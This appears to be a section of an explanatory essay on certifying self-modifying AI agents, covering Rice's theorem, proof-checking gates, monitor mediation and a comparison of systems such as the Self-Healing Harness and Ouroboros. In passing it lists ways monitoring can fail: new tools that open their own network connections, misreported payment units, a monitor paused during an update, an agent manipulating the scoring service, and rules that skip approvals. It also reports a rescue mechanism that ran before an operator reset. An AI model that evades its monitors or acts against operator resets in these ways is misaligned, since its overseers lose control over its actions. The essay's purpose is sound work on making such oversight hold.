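This refinement claim compares what the two checkers accept. It does not require K's theory to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out. Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa, from 2009, extends its own checker in steps of this kind. K′ can take larger steps and accept shorter proofs, but it can never certify anything that K could not. Expanding what the checker can certify, for example by adding an axiom about gift cards, requires a person to decide that the axiom is true.

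### Rice's theorem and the cost of refusing

No checker can recognise every safe program. The earlier argument about a tool that deletes a record only if some other program finishes is one case of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what a program computes, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, so a gate can always determine whether a patch is under ten lines long.

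Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, builds on this theorem to argue that general intelligence and certifiable safety conflict. Let Φ be the rule by which a system produces its next version, so that version x becomes Φ(x). The operator would like to know whether

x is safe ⇒ Φ(x) is safe.

Preserving safety is a property of behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies to it too. No algorithm can tell in general, from a certificate for the current version, whether the next version will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general. By this argument, an AI supervisor does not help, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be general and would need its own supervisor.

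In principle, a checker can examine every state of one particular machine with finite memory. But a program with just 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita shows that even the finite problem is intractable in the worst case, and that no single algorithm can settle it for all finite machines.

The mathematics does not rule out a useful gate, however, because a gate doesn't have to recognise every safe program. Let S be the set of safe programs and A the set the gate accepts. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm achieves A = S for every program. The operator needs only

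A ⊆ S,

and a gate achieves this by rejecting whatever comes without a valid proof. Undecidability then costs some good changes, but it does not let a bad one through.

A gate also has an easier task than the one in Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modification. It checks each new version after the agent has written it and either issues a new certificate or refuses, so it does not have to predict what the agent will become. Similarly, the regress of supervisors stops because a program that checks proofs can be much simpler than the agent that finds them.

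Gumbau Mezquita accepts that containment methods such as proof-carrying code can work, but says each sacrifices something, such as the system's freedom to change. The remaining disagreement is about how large the sacrifice is. For the refund routine it may be small, because the agent can make the proof easy by putting the approval test immediately before the payment. A gate that required a proof about the fairness of the model's replies would reject every change to the weights, so the agent could no longer learn by changing them. The theorem does not show how many useful changes fall between these extremes.

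Gumbau Mezquita's result about bounded checks is harder to answer. A system can go through a series of versions that all pass a finite test but still break the rule in cases the test does not cover. Refusing unproved changes protects only operators who ask for proofs, not those who rely on a fixed set of test conversations.

### The adaptation theorem

If a monitor enforces the contract, the operator does not need a proof about each version, but the monitor has to stay in force. The result by David and colleagues about long chains of changes, which they call an adaptation theorem, applies here. Its main premise is that every change p keeps a safe arrangement G of the system safe:

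Safe(G) ⇒ Safe(p(G)) for every G.

In the worked example, "safe" means only that the monitor is on, and a single true-or-false flag records whether it is. The agent can replace its model or double its number of tools, and the contract still holds as long as the flag stays true.

A real shop has no flag that guarantees mediation. For each change, someone would have to show that every payment, message and file operation still reaches the monitor before it happens, that a denial still stops it, and that the monitor still receives a correct description of it. A new courier tool that opens its own network connection breaks the first condition, even if the settings file still lists the monitor as on. A patch that makes the payment tool report amounts in dollars instead of cents breaks the last condition, because the monitor would record an $800 refund as $8.

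Whether an arbitrary change preserves mediation depends on the changed program's behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies here as well. With a sandbox, the operator does not have to check most changes individually. If the sandbox's only exits lead through the monitor, the operator can show once that no program inside can bypass the monitor, and any change made inside then preserves mediation. The operator still has to examine changes to the sandbox, the monitor and the code that describes events.

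The theorem compares the arrangement before a change with the one after it. If an update stops the monitor for two seconds and restarts it, both arrangements are safe, but the agent could make a payment while the monitor is stopped. To apply the theorem correctly, the operator has to count the update as two changes, and the one that stops the monitor does not preserve safety.

The theorem is useful because the shop only has to establish that the monitor stays intact. It doesn't have to prove again after every change that the agent keeps its spending limit and its disclosure rules, provided the monitor covers both. But David and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the monitor, so their theorem cannot show that a self-modifying agent will leave it alone, and something outside the agent has to ensure that it does.

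### What current systems keep out of reach

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let an agent write rules for its own future behaviour, but something outside the agent decides whether to keep them. Razzhigaev and colleagues let Ouroboros rewrite much more of itself. The table compares what these systems protect with the limits in two systems from the first section.

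| System | What the agent can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own Python code | The procedure that selects which versions to develop |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | Prompts, tools, memory and other harness files | The test verifier and the model settings |
| Self-Healing Harness | Written rules for its own behaviour | The scoring service, the gate, the stored test sessions and the record of accepted rules |
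| Ouroboros | Prompts, tools and core code | The spending limit, the stop command and the core of its written constitution; in some modes, also the files that govern review |

The Self-Healing Harness shows why the decision should not rest with the agent. After a failure, the agent proposes a rule. The gate replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two in which something worked well. It keeps the rule if some failure improves by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no score in any replayed session falls by that much. Over 16 runs, the gate rejected 383 rules after replay. Of these, 211 damaged something that used to work but improved the failure that prompted them, so an agent that looked only at that failure would have kept them.

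The protection depends on what the agent's tools can reach. Tayebati and colleagues keep the gate and its evidence beyond those tools, but they assume the agent does not try to get around this protection, and they offer no defence against one that manipulates the scoring service or stores instructions elsewhere. The gate can also act too late. If it has no suitable session to replay, it lets the new rule operate in the next three sessions and checks only whether the original failure recurs. A rule that solved the refund agent's problem by skipping approvals could pay out money before the gate decided, and the gate might then accept the rule.

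Ouroboros has a separate supervisor program that handles the operator's stop command before the agent processes it. The agent cannot raise its spending limit with its ordinary tools. To prevent the agent from getting approval for one change and installing another, the system takes a fingerprint of the change before and after review and aborts if the fingerprints differ. Razzhigaev and colleagues treat the choice of language model as a controlled setting, because switching to another provider's model can change what the agent refuses to do even when its code stays the same.

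The owner chooses how much of the checker the agent can edit. In "light" mode, the agent cannot edit its own code. In "advanced" mode, it can edit ordinary code but not the files that govern review. In "pro" mode, it can also edit those files if a panel of language models approves. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers can share the agent's blind spots. Mistakenly approving a change to the review files could weaken the review of every later change, including the one that would have corrected the mistake, whereas a mistaken change to the refund routine affects refunds until someone notices it.

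Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case of the agent resisting shutdown. In one incident, however, something deleted nearly all of the agent's uncommitted work, and a rescue mechanism from an earlier change started before an operator reset. They conclude that an agent's own recovery code may evolve, but that the supervisor must keep the power to halt it, replace it or restore an earlier version.
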